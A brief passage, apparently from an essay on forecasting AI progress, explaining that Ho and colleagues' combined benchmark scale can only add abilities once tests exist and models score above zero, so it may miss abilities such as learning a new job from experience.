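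Ho and colleagues' combined scale is a partial exception because it adds harder benchmarks as models become able to solve them. But it can include an ability only after someone has built a test for it and models have begun to score above zero. If AGI requires an ability that no current model has, such as learning a new job from a few weeks of experience, all of these estimates could show rapid progress while models still lacked that ability.
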